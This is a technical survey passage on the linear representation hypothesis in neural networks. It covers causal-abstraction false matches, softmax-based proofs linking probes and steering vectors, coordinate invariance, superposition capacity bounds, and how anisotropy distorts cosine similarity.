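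In practice, the match worked even for networks that fail the fifth condition. In one task, the network must decide whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On an untrained three-layer network, a nonlinear φ reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on this task, where guessing gives about 50%. On the task with the two names, it reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters, including the two smallest sizes, which never learn the task even with training.

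The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex φ was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely and were nearly perfect only at the end.

Without a restriction on φ, then, the claim "this network has a variable for the subject's gender, and the variable controls the pronoun" could be true of a network that has learned nothing about pronouns. Requiring φ to be linear means the claim can fail, so a successful swap is informative. But the swap experiment can't justify the restriction, because nonlinear maps pass the same test, often with higher scores. To prefer the linear account, researchers have to assume something about how networks encode features, which makes linearity a premise of the causal claim as well as a finding.

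Sutter and colleagues think the linear maps' close fit to training intuitively favours the linear hypothesis, but admit they can't turn that intuition into an argument. Elhage and colleagues point out that later layers start by taking inner products, which is one independent reason for the premise. Testing on new kinds of input could also provide some support, since the nonlinear match broke down when the training and test sentences used different names.

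The premise may also shape what researchers find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Most searches had used linear maps, which weakens this as evidence for linearity.

### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting φ to linear functions doesn't rule out every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made the gender of a subject appear to control the number of its verb, a rule that no competent model of English follows. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

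The algebra of the swap shows how this can happen. With an invertible linear map instead of a rotation, swapping one coordinate gives

h′ = h_B + ⟨b, h_A − h_B⟩s, with ⟨b, s⟩ = 1.

The map uses the vector b to read a difference between the inputs and the vector s to write it into the activation. In a rotation they are the same vector, but here they can differ. Suppose the first coordinate encodes gender (0 for the man, 1 for the woman), and the model uses a plural verb whenever the second coordinate exceeds 1. Both sentences have singular subjects, so their activations are (0, 0) and (1, 0). With b = (1, 0.5) and s = (0, 2), swapping from the woman's activation into the man's gives (0, 2), and the verb becomes plural. A difference in gender has changed the verb's number, although the model never connects the two.

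Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They found one in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. Rotations alone had weaker effects, but they can also produce false matches under stricter conditions.

Wu and others replied to Makelov and colleagues that a faithful representation may overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't by itself make a swap misleading. The gender example also bears on this reply, since the model may well use both directions there, just not together.

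False matches are harder to spot when the proposed algorithm is plausible. A model adding 27 and 64, for example, might use a variable for whether to carry a one. In Llama-3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps changed the tens digit as that algorithm predicts. Removing the subspace lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. As in the gender example, the direction that separated the inputs was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions could be aligned.

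## Where the senses coincide: the output layer

In the false match between gender and verb number, the swap used one vector to read a difference and an unrelated one to write it. At the output layer of a language model, though, the vector used to read a concept can determine the vector used to change it. Park and colleagues proved this in three steps, which connect the subspace, decodability and intervention senses but don't involve the additive sense.

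The proofs need strong assumptions. Each concept must have two values and come with word pairs whose vector differences are exactly parallel. There must also be enough freely varying concepts to form a basis, with as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions. The results cover only the final activation λ and the word vectors γ(y), whereas much of the experimental work concerns middle layers.

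### Word differences give a probe

Suppose the gender pairs share the direction γ̄, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = αγ̄ with α > 0. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the denominator, which leaves

log [P(queen | λ) / P(king | λ)] = ⟨λ, γ(queen)⟩ − ⟨λ, γ(king)⟩
= ⟨λ, γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩ = α⟨λ, γ̄⟩.

The log-odds of the concept are therefore a linear function of the activation, with γ̄ as the probe vector. In the earlier example, "queen" minus "king" was (2, 1) and "woman" minus "man" was (4, 2), so γ̄ = (2, 1), with α = 1 for the first pair and α = 2 for the second. For a context with λ = (1, −1), the dot product with γ̄ is 2 − 1 = 1. Multiplying by α gives log-odds of 1 for "queen" over "king" and 2 for "woman" over "man", or odds of about 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1.

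Since α is always positive, the more probable word in every pair must be on the same side of the concept in a given context. A model that made "king" more probable than "queen" but "bride" more probable than "groom" after the same words would violate the definition. Real models probably do this sometimes, so the theorem can only hold approximately for them.

The probe also reads the upcoming word, which may differ from what the text is about. For example, after "She is married to the", it should favour "king" even though the sentence is about a woman.

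Unlike a probe trained on text, γ̄ leaves out correlations between concepts, such as French texts being mostly about men. Park and colleagues tested γ̄ on 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, separated the two languages, but the gender direction did not.

### Context differences give a steering vector

On the context side, λ̄ is the shared difference between contexts that changes the odds of the target concept W but not of any freely varying concept Z. By the log-odds formula, these two requirements become

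⟨λ̄, γ̄_W⟩ > 0 and ⟨λ̄, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0.

Adding c·λ̄ to the activation then gives the word pair for W the log-odds

α⟨λ + cλ̄, γ̄_W⟩ = α⟨λ, γ̄_W⟩ + cα⟨λ̄, γ̄_W⟩,

which rise steadily with c. In the same formula for Z, the last term is zero and the odds stay put. So λ̄ is a steering vector in the intervention sense.

In the cat-and-happy example, the representation vector for "cat" meets both requirements, with the two probe vectors in place of γ̄_W and γ̄_Z.

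### Two kinds of object in the same format

A probe vector has the same length as a steering vector, so it can be added to the activation, but whether this steers the model depends on the coordinates.

Multiply every activation by an invertible matrix A and every word vector by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse. The inner products don't change, because

⟨Ah, A⁻ᵀb⟩ = hᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀb = ⟨h, b⟩.

The model then makes the same predictions as before. The training objective depends only on those predictions, so it has the same value in both sets of coordinates. A steering vector s is a difference between activations, so it becomes As, while a probe vector b has to become A⁻ᵀb to give the same readings.

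The table shows two such changes applied to the text with strength 3 for "cat" and 2 for "happy". One doubles the second number of every activation, and the other subtracts the second number from the first.

| | Original | Second number doubled | Second number subtracted from first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (5, 2) | (5, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Representation vector, "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
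| Representation vector, "happy" | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Probe vector, "cat" | (1, −1) | (1, −½) | (1, 0) |
| Probe vector, "happy" | (0, 1) | (0, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Angle between the two "cat" vectors | 45° | 27° | 0° |

The probes output 3 and 2 in every column, but the angle between the cat probe and the cat representation vector takes three different values. If we treated the cat probe like a steering vector and doubled its second number, it would become (1, −2) and output 5 − 8 = −3 instead of 3.

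Yao and colleagues proved that only one rule for turning probe vectors into steering vectors works in all coordinates, and it always gives zero. For example, the happy probe (0, 1) uses only the second number of an activation, so it stays the same if we double the first number of every activation or add the second number to the first. A steering vector (s₁, s₂) that depended only on this probe would have to stay the same too. But doubling turns it into (2s₁, s₂), so s₁ = 0, and adding turns it into (s₁ + s₂, s₂), so s₂ = 0.

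This is one reason to expect what *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls a predict/control discrepancy. The paper cites several studies in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it. Correlations in a probe's training data can also make the two vectors differ.

The two vectors coincide under some restrictions on length and angle. An exact probe has ⟨a, b⟩ = 1, so if both vectors also have length 1, the cosine between them is 1 and they are equal. Garg and colleagues proved an approximate version of this. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) notes that feature vectors can serve as their own probes if they are almost orthogonal. But lengths and angles depend on the coordinates, so these conditions can hold in one column of the table and fail in another.

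### An inner product that connects them

In the right-hand column, each feature has one vector for both reading and writing it. Park and colleagues' third result gives a condition under which this is true of every concept at the output layer.

An inner product can weight and mix the coordinates. Let ⟨u, v⟩_C = ⟨u, Mv⟩, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive inner product with itself. Park and colleagues call this a causal inner product if it makes freely varying concepts orthogonal, so that ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C = 0. For such an M,

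⟨Mγ̄_W, γ̄_W⟩ > 0 and ⟨Mγ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩ = 0.

These conditions define the steering vector λ̄. In a space of d dimensions, the vectors orthogonal to d − 1 independent directions form a single line, and the positive sign picks one half of it, so Mγ̄_W and λ̄ point the same way. The proof needs a full basis of concepts for this step.

For "cat" and "happy", the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) maps the probe (1, −1) to the representation vector (1, 0) and the probe (0, 1) to the representation vector (1, 1).

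To find M for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that freely varying concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a randomly chosen word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves d numbers undetermined, and they had no principle for choosing them. The simplest choice is the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors, which gives

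λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄.

They used this formula to compute the gender vector that turned "king" into "queen" after "Long live the". The formula doesn't contradict Yao and colleagues' proof, because it uses the whole vocabulary as well as the probe. When the coordinates change, the covariance changes with them, and λ̄ becomes Aλ̄, as a steering vector should.

With this inner product, most pairs among the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal, though whitening alone may produce some of this orthogonality. The theorem would require 4,096 independent directions. Requiring a steering vector to be orthogonal to the other 26 concepts still leaves at least 4,070 dimensions of possible vectors, so the choice among them depends almost entirely on the assumption about the vocabulary. The successful steering is better evidence for the formula than the orthogonality is.

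### Concepts without word pairs

Many concepts that researchers want to steer, such as truthfulness, have no word pairs. "The earth is flat" is false, but no single token makes it false. Nguyen and Leng (2025) raise this objection in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. They add that word pairs are ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ not only in gender but also in their first letter and their rank in a deck of cards.

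Nguyen and Leng instead take pairs of contrasting prompts and subtract one prompt's activation from the other's. They assume that the differences, rescaled to length 1, scatter around the concept's direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the direction that makes the observed differences most probable, is then the direction of the sum of the rescaled differences. In LLaMA-2, they got nearly the same directions whether they measured length in the ordinary way or with a whitening map based on Park and colleagues' inner product.

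One test used a truthfulness direction computed from six questions with right and wrong answers. Using this direction to choose answers with the 7B chat model gave 59.7% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a benchmark with tempting false answers. Asking the model directly gave about 32%. At the last layer, gender and capitalisation directions shifted the odds among "king", "queen" and "King" as intended.

The method covers more concepts but explains less, because Nguyen and Leng assume that a binary concept has a direction when they define it as a unit vector. Their estimate doesn't guarantee that adding this direction leaves other concepts unchanged, so experiments have to establish that.

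### Words outside the pairs

Even with exact word pairs, the steering theorem covers only comparisons within a pair. Suppose that after "He is my" a model assigns 40% to "father", 10% to "mother" and 50% to "friend". A steering vector that makes "mother" 16 times as likely relative to both other words changes these probabilities to 16%, 64% and 20%. The odds between "mother" and "father" have changed as intended, but "friend" has lost more than half its probability. Ideally, "friend" would have stayed at 50%, with "father" at 10% and "mother" at 40%.

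Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, address this problem. They call adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch" and add it instead to the average word vector that the model predicts,

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | λ)γ(y).

They then look for the activation that produces the new average. Among all activations with the same probe reading, this one changes the next-word probabilities least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In practice, they get there in small steps that approximately satisfy

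Δλ = ε·Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹b.

This resembles the formula for λ̄, but the covariance now weights each word by its current probability instead of equally. The best direction therefore depends on the context and changes as the intervention proceeds. The intervention sense requires one fixed vector, which may be too simple even at the output layer.

In Gemma-3-4B, they steered a sentence ending in "to build and" towards third-person verbs. Adding the probe vector moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", whereas the new method moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". The new method also preserved unrelated probabilities better across the other concepts they tested. Plain addition often did well when the vector was a difference between average activations, which is the right kind of object to add.

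### Which claims survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues generalized the point about coordinates in September 2026, arguing that a claim about representations is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates merely redescribe the same representation. They regard the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims because its versions concern different kinds of object and hold under different changes of coordinates. The table gives three groups of changes, where Q is a rotation or reflection, r is a positive number and t is a fixed shift. Each row keeps everything in the rows above it.

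| Allowed change | What it also keeps |
|---|---|
| Affine map: h becomes Ah + t | Parallel differences, the dimension of a subspace, whether one subspace contains another |
| Similarity: h becomes rQh + t | Angles, cosines, orthogonality, the order of the principal components |
| Isometry: h becomes Qh + t | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector, an autoencoder's squared error |

The formulas for all four senses still hold after any affine map, provided each vector is transformed by its own rule and the later layers are adjusted to match. The usual evidence for them often changes under such a map, because it relies on angles or lengths, which the hypothesis doesn't require. For example, a cosine near zero between two concepts depends on how angles are defined, and a comparison of steering coefficients depends on the definition of length.

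Sometimes the architecture determines which changes to allow. An attention block computes vectors called queries and keys and uses only their inner products, so multiplying the queries by Λ and the keys by Λ⁻ᵀ does not change the output. (Models that encode position by rotating these vectors allow fewer such changes, but those changes can still alter the angles between keys.) One published method saves memory by discarding keys that have a high cosine similarity with other keys. Yao and colleagues point out that it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

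Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights, in which every angle and length has a definite value, but they argue that such a value describes only those weights and the training run that produced them. To claim more, researchers must show that the value is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they rarely do. Park and colleagues' results suggest that checking this matters. With the ordinary inner product, most freely varying concepts were close to orthogonal in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B that inner product failed to capture the concepts' relations.

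Someone who only wants to steer one model can ignore other training runs. But even within one model, the angle between two steering vectors doesn't determine whether they interfere. The vectors for "cat" and "happy" don't interfere, although they are far from orthogonal.

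## Where the senses come apart: proofs and counterexamples

The softmax proofs connect three of the senses at the output layer. Elsewhere in a network, most of the links between the senses hold only under an extra condition or don't hold at all. Each row of the table is a sense we assume, and each column is a sense that might follow from it.

| Assumed sense | Subspace | Decodability | Additive | Intervention |
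|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace | – | Implies if other features can't combine to shift the activation along the same line | Implies if all features have shared differences, no two are parallel and every combination occurs | Implies if later layers use the feature and the shift has a fixed length |
| Decodability | Implies if probes transfer stably to new combinations | – | Implies if probes transfer stably to new combinations | Does not imply |
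| Additive | Implies | Implies if the feature's vector is not a combination of the others | – | Implies if later layers use the feature |
| Intervention | Does not imply | Does not imply | Does not imply | – |

The two conditional entries under "Intervention" apply only to changing a feature from absent to present. If activations are additive, adding a feature's vector to a text's activation gives the activation of the same text with that feature, so later layers compute the same result from it, though activations at other positions in the text may still carry the old value. Adding a larger multiple of the vector can produce activations that no text has, and additivity doesn't determine the effect of those activations.

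Lee and colleagues argue in an appendix that the subspace, decodability and intervention senses connect at every layer. They use the shared difference v as both the probe vector and the direction added, so adding αv changes the reading from ⟨v, h⟩ to ⟨v, h⟩ + α‖v‖². But this holds for any vector in any network, so it doesn't show that the reading was right or that the output changes. In the cat-and-happy example, using the shared difference for "cat" as a probe gave the wrong reading.

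### What additivity guarantees

Suppose activations are additive and two texts x₀ and x₁ differ only in feature j. When we subtract one activation from the other, the constant a₀ and every other feature's term cancel, leaving

h(x₁) − h(x₀) = (zⱼ(x₁) − zⱼ(x₀))aⱼ.

The difference always lies along aⱼ. For a yes/no feature, it also always has the same length, which is more than the subspace sense requires.

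The reverse needs more than one feature. Suppose two yes/no features have shared difference directions a and b, and we go from a text with neither to a text with both. Adding the first feature and then the second moves the activation by αa + β′b. Adding them in the other order moves it by βb + α′a. Both routes end at the same activation, so

(α − α′)a = (β − β′)b.

If a and b aren't parallel, both sides must be zero. Each feature then makes the same contribution whether or not the other is present, and repeating the argument for every pair of features gives the additive formula. If a and b are parallel, the argument fails. For example, if h = z₁ + 2z₂ + z₁z₂, each feature always raises h, but the first raises it by 1 when the second is absent and by 2 when the second is present.

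Additivity also gives exact linear decoding when the feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Let p be the part of aⱼ at right angles to all the other feature vectors. Independence guarantees that p isn't zero, so we can set

bⱼ = p / ‖p‖².

Then ⟨bⱼ, aⱼ⟩ = 1 and ⟨bⱼ, aᵢ⟩ = 0 for every other feature i. Subtracting the constant ⟨bⱼ, a₀⟩ from the reading gives exactly zⱼ. For "cat", the part of (1, 0) at right angles to (1, 1) is (½, −½), whose squared length is ½. Dividing by ½ gives the cat probe (1, −1).

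A space of d dimensions has room for at most d independent vectors, so this proof doesn't cover superposition.

### Two features in one number

The smallest case of superposition stores two yes/no features in a single number:

h = z₁ + 2z₂.

A text with neither feature has activation 0, one with only the first has 1, one with only the second has 2, and one with both has 3. The activation is additive, and the first feature always shifts it by 1. But the first feature is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no threshold separates texts that have it from texts that don't. The same alternation made the onion representation unreadable.

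A nonlinear decoder can recover the first feature by checking whether h is odd. A linear decoder can recover the second with a threshold of 1.5. An activation can therefore have two additive features, only one of which is linearly decodable. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a boundary can be linear in the feature values but nonlinear in the activations. Prieto and colleagues use the term "non-linear superposition" for features that no linear decoder can recover.

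The first feature can also be edited, within limits. Adding 1 to the activation of a text without the feature gives the activation of the same text with it. But adding 2 to an activation of 0 switches on the second feature instead, so the first feature doesn't meet the full intervention sense, which requires the effect to rise steadily with the amount added.

### Readable features without a shared difference

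Now let

h = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂).

The first two coordinates give both features exactly, so decodability holds. Adding the first feature moves the activation by (1, 0, 0) if the second is absent and by (1, 0, 1) if it is present. These shifts are 45 degrees apart, so the subspace sense fails. The additive sense also fails, because h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither) = (0, 0, 1) instead of zero.

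Both senses hold again if "both features present" counts as a third feature, with the vector (0, 0, 1), as with "happy cat" earlier. Two texts that differ only in the first feature must then agree on the third, which is possible only when the second feature is absent, so the shift is always (1, 0, 0).

Decodability does imply additivity under a strong condition on transfer. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied yes/no concepts and probes trained on only some of their combinations. If every permitted training set produces a probe that classifies all the combinations correctly, and these probes assign the same confidences, then each activation must be a sum of vectors, one per concept, and the difference vectors of different concepts must be orthogonal.

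The proof relies on gradient descent, which pushes a probe towards the widest possible margin. In the product example, a probe for z₁ trained on the texts with neither feature, only the first, and only the second learns the rule h₁ > ½, which also correctly classifies the text with both. If the probe is instead trained on the texts with neither feature, only the second, and both, it learns the rule h₁ + h₃ > 1. The text with only the first feature then falls on the boundary, because its h₁ + h₃ is exactly 1.

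Real models fit this conclusion only partly. Uselis and colleagues projected activations from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families of vision models onto the directions that the probes use. Sums of concept vectors then explained about 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models that were closer to additive also classified unseen combinations more accurately, as the theory suggests.

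### Reading without control, and control without reading

A single toy output layer can show both how a readable feature can have no effect and how an effective steering vector can encode nothing. Let the vocabulary have four words with these vectors:

- "king" (0, 0, 0)
- "queen" (1, 0, 0)
- "roi" (0, 0, 1)
- "reine" (1, 0, 1)

Let every text have a final activation (p, q, 0), where p measures how strongly the text favours female words and q is 1 if the text contains a question. "King" and "roi" score 0, while "queen" and "reine" score p.

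A probe can read q perfectly from the second coordinate. But q appears in none of the scores, so adding any amount to that coordinate doesn't change the output. This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' steering theorem, which covers only pairs of contexts that change the model's predictions.

The third coordinate, by contrast, works for steering but not for probing. Adding (0, 0, c) multiplies the odds of "roi" against "king" by eᶜ and doesn't change the odds of "queen" against "king", so (0, 0, c) is a perfectly selective steering vector for French. But the third coordinate is 0 for every text, so a probe can't use it to distinguish French from English.

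This example follows one in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024). In general, activations span one subspace and differences between word vectors span another, and only the part where the two interact affects the predictions. In the toy model that part is one-dimensional, although the activation has three coordinates. Deleting the second and third coordinates wouldn't change any prediction, but q would no longer be readable. We therefore can't tell from the model's behaviour on texts whether it encodes q.

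Marconato and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Those conditions must exclude properties like the readability of q.

In real networks it is harder to show that later layers ignore a feature, and failed steering is only weak evidence that they do. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that steering did not correct errors in medical language models even though probes could decode the relevant information. But erasing that information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the models used it. Steering may have failed because no fixed vector could correct the errors, or because the researchers used the wrong one.

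Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways are real cases of control through a direction that normally carries no signal. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for cases where steering works but decoding fails, using six models and 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses. Each steering vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. To decode the answers, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers.

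Nadaf expected to find cases where the answer was decodable but steering failed. This happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 others, steering worked even though the logit lens didn't find the right answer at any layer. The answer may still have been linearly decodable in those 10, because the logit lens is one fixed readout and a trained linear probe might have done better. A nonlinear probe did find the answer in five of them. Steering can also work before the answer is present, since a vector that causes later layers to produce an antonym doesn't have to contain the antonym.

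### How many features fit

Sparsity makes superposition possible. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes/no features have eight combinations, so linear probes in two dimensions must get at least one feature wrong for some combination. Uselis and colleagues prove that, in general, linearly reading n concepts that can combine freely requires at least n dimensions. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions only if most combinations never occur.

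Garg and colleagues asked how far this can go if at most k of m features are present in any text. Activations are additive, and strengths lie between −1 and 1. The number of dimensions d then depends on the decoder:

- With a suitable nonlinear decoder, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough.
- With linear probes accurate to within ε, on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough, and at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

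The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder chooses the feature strengths with the smallest total size among those that reproduce the activation. Suppose three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature at strength 1 reproduces it, and so do the first two together at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. The totals are 1 and 1.4, so the decoder chooses the single feature.

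A counting argument suggests why k·log(m/k) is the natural scale for d. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of m is roughly k·log(m/k), so if each coordinate can reliably hold only a fixed amount of information, d can't be much smaller than that. A matching lower bound exists for nonlinear recovery that tolerates small errors.

For the linear upper bound, give every feature a vector whose entries are randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, and use the same vector as its probe. The reading of feature i is then

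zᵢ + the sum of zⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ over the other features present.

At most k features interfere, so the error stays below ε if every inner product between different vectors is smaller than ε/k in absolute value. For one pair, the probability that the inner product exceeds this limit is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k²). There are about m²/2 pairs, so some choice of signs works for all of them once d is above roughly 4k²·log m/ε². The bound grows as k² because random inner products shrink only as 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

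The lower bound must hold for every choice of representation and probe vectors. The inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ form an m × m matrix whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. The matrix has rank at most d, meaning at most d linearly independent rows. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a low-rank matrix can't have ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.

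Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are many such pairs and that some probe picks up interference from at least 2k other features. The interference from at least k of those features has the same sign. A text with exactly k of these same-sign features pushes the probe's reading of an absent feature past ε, so the probe fails.

The table gives the three expressions with natural logarithms and all constants dropped, so only the way they grow is meaningful.

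| Features present (k) | Features in total (m) | Nonlinear, enough | Linear, necessary | Linear, enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 million | 495 | 6,300 | 34,500 |
| 100 | 1 million | 920 | 20,000 | 138,000 |
| 50 | 1 billion | 840 | 10,700 | 51,800 |

Increasing the total number of features a thousandfold multiplies each figure by 1.5 to 1.7. Doubling the number present at once roughly doubles the nonlinear figure but multiplies the linear ones by three or four.

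Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the middle row with a typical activation of 4,096 dimensions, which is more than 920 but far fewer than 20,000. That comparison proves little because it leaves out the constants. The random construction for the top row, with its constants included, guarantees an error below ½ only when there are at least about 550,000 dimensions.

The quadratic dimension requirement also arises because the probes must work on every sparse combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that they work with high probability on a given combination when the feature vectors are random. On the order of k·log m dimensions are then enough. For the top row, Vompa's formula gives about 7,600 dimensions for all million readings to be within ½ with 99% probability, if there is no other noise. That is within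 the range of large current models. But trained feature vectors aren't random, and linear readings may fail specifically on unusual combinations, such as Vompa's "Christmas in July".

The worst-case bound also holds for yes/no features. Garg and colleagues prove it for probes that only have to put each text on the correct side of a threshold, so it also holds for a single neuron with an increasing activation function.

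Nonlinear decoding is also difficult in practice because the decoder must know the feature vectors. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, a nonlinear decoder given the true vectors recovered new combinations of features almost perfectly. It did not do so with vectors learned by a sparse autoencoder, because many of them pointed in the wrong direction. A model might decode its own features more easily than researchers can. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out this kind of step-by-step decoding, so a model could use features that no linear probe can read.

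### Probe and representation vectors at right angles

The random construction uses the same vector to store a feature and to read it. Garg and colleagues also show how far apart the two can be. Start with nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, one vector cᵢ for each feature and two extra ones, a* and b*. Then set

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

Every representation vector now has a large component along a*, and every probe vector has one along b*. With two features and λ = 3, four dimensions are enough for an exact version:

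- representation vectors a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0)
- probe vectors b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3)

The probes are perfect, since ⟨b₁, a₁⟩ = 1 and ⟨b₁, a₂⟩ = 0, and likewise for the second feature. But each vector has length √10, so the cosine between a₁ and b₁ is only 0.1, while the cosine between a₁ and a₂ is 0.9. Both probes give no weight to the third coordinate, which varies from text to text, and a large weight to the fourth, which is always 0.

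In general, the cosine between a feature's own two vectors is 1/(1 + λ²), and the cosine between different features' vectors is λ²/(1 + λ²). A larger λ therefore brings a feature's own vectors closer to a right angle and different features' vectors closer together. With many features, the underlying vectors are only nearly orthogonal, and λ magnifies their overlaps. The number of dimensions the proof requires grows with (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3. For a fixed λ, it grows only as k²·log m, where m is the number of features.

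Limiting the lengths rules this out. A probe accurate to within ε must have ⟨aᵢ, bᵢ⟩ > 1 − ε, because it has to read a text in which only feature i is present, at strength 1. If no vector is longer than γ, then

cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) = ⟨aᵢ, bᵢ⟩ / (‖aᵢ‖·‖bᵢ‖) > (1 − ε)/γ².

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 1.1, the cosine is at least 0.74. In the limit of exact probes and vectors of length 1, a feature's two vectors coincide, and the vectors of different features are orthogonal.

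Trained probes can be far from that limit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared its probe vectors with the difference between the two classes' average activations, and with Cov(h)b, the covariance matrix of the activations times the probe vector. The difference between the averages was almost identical in direction to Cov(h)b, with a median cosine of 0.99. The median cosine between the probe vector and Cov(h)b was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The probe vectors also varied more with the choice of training questions.

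The gap arises because some of a probe's weights serve only to cancel noise, as the −1 in the cat probe cancels happiness. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the vector used to read a concept a filter, and the direction in which the concept moves activations a pattern. It favours using the pattern to specify a concept.

If activations are additive and the features are uncorrelated, multiplying an exact probe vector b by Cov(h) gives a multiple of the feature's representation vector. When "cat" and "happy" are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, Cov(h) is the matrix that turned their probe vectors into representation vectors in the output-layer example. If happy texts are more often about cats, the product for "cat" also includes a multiple of the representation vector for "happy", as does the difference between the class averages.

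## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions in claims about angles and lengths

Researchers usually compare a probe vector with a representation vector by computing their cosine similarity, which depends on how activations are distributed in the space as well as on what they encode. Transformer activations cluster around a common direction, and a few of their coordinates have very large values. Either property can give unrelated texts a high cosine similarity.

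### Two ways to inflate a cosine

Vectors are anisotropic if they favour some directions over others. Suppose every activation is a shared mean of length 3 plus a deviation of length 1, and two unrelated texts have the activations

(3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1).

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have inner product 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.9. Subtracting the mean (3, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If the mean has length m, the cosine before subtraction is m²/(m² + 1), so a mean of length 10 gives 0.99.

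An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are far larger or more variable than those of the rest. Suppose the first of 4,096 coordinates is 100 for every text and the others are randomly +1 or −1. The inner product of two activations is then about 10,000, because the products of the other coordinates nearly cancel. Each activation has a squared length of 14,095, so the cosine is about 10,000/14,095, or 0.71. Without the first coordinate, the cosine would nearly always be within 0.05 of zero.

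Centring, which means subtracting the mean, also fixes this second example. But suppose the first coordinate is 100 in half the texts and −100 in the other half. The mean is then zero, so centring changes nothing. Every cosine is about 0.71 if the two texts' first coordinates have the same sign, and about −0.71 otherwise.

The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine between random pairs. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) adds a second, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. In the first example this ratio is 3/√10, or about 0.95, and its square is 0.9, the same as the cosine. With a coordinate that is 100 or −100 equally often, both measures are close to zero, so neither detects the problem.

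### What researchers found in BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2

The average-cosine measure comes from *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), a study of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Such a high baseline can reverse a conclusion. For example, if one word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the word varies more across contexts than two random words differ from each other, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context has little effect. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from every similarity score.

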